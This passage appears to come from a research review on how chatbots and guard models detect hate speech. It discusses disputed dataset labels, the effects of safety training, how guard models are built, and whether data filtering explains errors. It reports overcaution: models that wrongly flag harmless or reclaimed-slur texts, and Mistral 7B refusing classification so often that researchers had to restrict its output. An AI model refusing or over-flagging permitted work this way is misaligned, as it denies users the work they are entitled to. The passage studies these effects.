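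Unfamiliar vocabulary is an unlikely cause, since Hy4 understood the same insult when it was aimed at someone else. Filtering might have removed examples of misogyny from a model's training data, since most of the word lists and toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier compared removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. But labels or safety training that emphasized other groups could produce the same gap. Wang and Song did not test these explanations, and the four chatbots they studied all come from Chinese companies, so the pattern may not hold for others.

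Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not reliably help. Hy4's gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. The definition does not list immigrants, and adding it widened Hy4's gap for them from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's output gave their absence from the list as the reason for passing hostile statements that it had previously caught.

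### Disputed labels

Some apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as hate speech. All four chatbots in Wang and Song's study mislabelled the same 26 HateCheck cases, compared with fewer than three expected if their errors were unrelated. HateCheck labels 24 of these cases, such as "You are human garbage", as not hateful because they attack individuals or unprotected groups. The chatbots detected the abuse but used a broader definition of hate.

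The low scores on HateXplain have a similar explanation, at least in part. Its labels distinguish hateful posts from merely offensive ones, and *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of the disagreement among the dataset's annotators was over this distinction. GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the posts that most annotators had labeled hateful, but only 49% of the posts it flagged had that label. A platform that wanted to remove both hateful and offensive posts might count many of the other flags as correct.

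Decider, a model with about two billion parameters, scored 0.801 on Measuring Hate Speech, well above both OpenAI chatbots. It scored far below both on HateCheck and DynaHate, and no better than either on HateXplain. Its lead on Measuring Hate Speech more likely reflects a closer match with the annotators' standard, or earlier exposure to the dataset, than a better understanding of insults.

A clearer definition does not reliably resolve these disagreements. Paschalides and colleagues tested seven models on four datasets, with and without each dataset's definition. Across the 28 comparisons, adding the definition significantly improved agreement with the labels eight times and significantly reduced it eight times. Agreement fell on three of the four datasets even for CoPE, which its developers trained to apply whatever policy the user supplies.

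### Before and after safety training

If safety training causes an error, the same model should do better before that training. The closest comparison on hate speech is *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* by Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), which tested standard models against "uncensored" ones with minimal safety training. The standard models labelled 69.0% of texts correctly by a strict measure, and the uncensored ones 64.1%. A 2025 version of the paper gave the standard models 78.7%, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

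The result is evidence against the idea that safety training generally makes models worse at detecting abuse. But the two groups may differ in other ways, and Selvaganapathy and Nasim warn that the comparison does not isolate safety training. Removing a model's refusals can also change how well it follows instructions. For example, when they asked the models to adopt political personas, the uncensored models' labels shifted more. Both groups had serious trouble with irony.

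Safety training can make a model miss offensive text or flag harmless text. *Two Wrongs, No Right* found that the open model Zephyr labeled 72.9% of offensive texts as harmless and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others. On a separate hate speech task, a Mistral model wrongly flagged 60.4% of the harmless texts. The best-known Zephyr models are fine-tuned versions of Mistral's, so pretraining probably explains little of the difference. None of the study's four prompting methods corrected the errors across all the models.

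Outright refusal is easier to identify, and it used to be a larger problem. Mistral 7B refused so often that Melis and colleagues used software to restrict its answers to the permitted labels. Paschalides and colleagues got a valid label from every model for all 12,975 texts, but they had also restricted the chatbots to a fixed format, so the chatbots might still refuse in ordinary conversation.

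*The Alignment Veto* (2025) tracks refusal across the training of a single model, using sensitive questions about culture rather than hate speech. The open model OLMo-32B refused more of these questions after each stage of post-training, while its accuracy on those it answered improved. This suggests that post-training suppressed answers without erasing knowledge, but accuracy could also have risen because the model declined the hardest questions.

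Researchers could repeat the test with hate speech, since OLMo's developers release versions from several stages of training. They would need to count refusals separately from wrong labels. They would also need to give the base version a few worked examples, because it has not been trained to follow instructions and might fail for that reason alone.

### How developers build a guard model

A guard model usually starts as a pretrained general language model. Its developers write a policy that divides unsafe content into categories, then collect posts, user requests and chatbot answers. People or a stronger model label each example according to the policy. The developers then fine-tune the model on these examples until it predicts the right label for new text.

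The designs differ mainly in their policies and outputs. Llama Guard 3 has 14 harm categories, while MD-Judge, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, has 66. According to Stranisci and colleagues, Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial" when the answer depends on context or policy, which suits reclaimed slurs better than a forced choice between safe and unsafe. ShieldGemma takes a text and a written policy and calculates the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the text breaks the policy. Chance and Chang counted probabilities above 0.5 as violations.

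This training might repair a gap left by filtering, because the labelled examples can contain the language that the filter removed. If a general model has seen few affectionate uses of "bastard", developers can train the guard on several thousand, labelled safe, alongside hostile uses labelled unsafe. The guard doesn't need to write such messages, so toxic output is not much of a worry.

How well fine-tuning repairs the effects of filtering depends on what the labeled examples cover. If the examples of "bastard" are all hostile, fine-tuning will teach the guard model to flag the word, even if the general model could tell hostile uses from harmless ones. Labels also carry much less information than the conversations in which people use the words. In the 28-model experiment, the filtered models still detected abuse slightly less well than the unfiltered ones after thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

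Chance and Chang expected that, because of this narrow training, guard models would handle reclaimed slurs worse than the general models paired with them. They found no consistent pattern. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, but Llama Guard 3 almost tied with Llama 3, and WildGuard did much worse than its counterpart. The comparison was also uneven, because the general models had to decide whether a slur was reclaimed, while Llama Guard and WildGuard only judged whether the text was unsafe or harmful. The researchers counted a yes as "derogatory".

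A cleaner experiment would fine-tune two general models into guard models on the same labelled examples, where the general models differ only in whether their pretraining corpus was filtered. If the guards made the same mistakes, the labelled examples would have made up for any difference the filtering caused.

### Tracing errors to a filter

Only the developer could run such an experiment on most commercial systems. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. The systems often gave the same sentence very different scores, especially when it concerned certain groups. *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, an account of the study by the Annenberg School for Communication at the researchers' university, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's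 moderation service flagged slurs even in positive sentences.

Models may label friendly uses of slurs as unsafe because a filter removed most such uses from their training data. Post-training could also have taught them to treat every slur as unsafe, or their developers could have chosen that policy deliberately. All three causes would produce the same label, so outsiders can't tell from the label which one is responsible.

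*Digital Guardians* (2025), which tested GPT-4 and two moderation services on comments from German newspapers, notes that neither the underlying models nor their training data are public. Melis and colleagues make a similar point about the training data for Llama 3 and Mistral, even though anyone can download those models. Researchers with a model's weights can test whether it represents a distinction internally, but they can't tell from them which documents the developer removed.

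Even a full description of the filter would not show whether it caused a chatbot's mistakes. Suppose a company disclosed that it had removed every page containing a particular slur from the training data, and its chatbot then misread friendly uses of the word. The filter would be an obvious possible cause, but the chatbot might have made the same mistake without it. To find out, the company would have to train a second model on the unfiltered corpus, give both models the same post-training, and compare how they label the same uses of the word.
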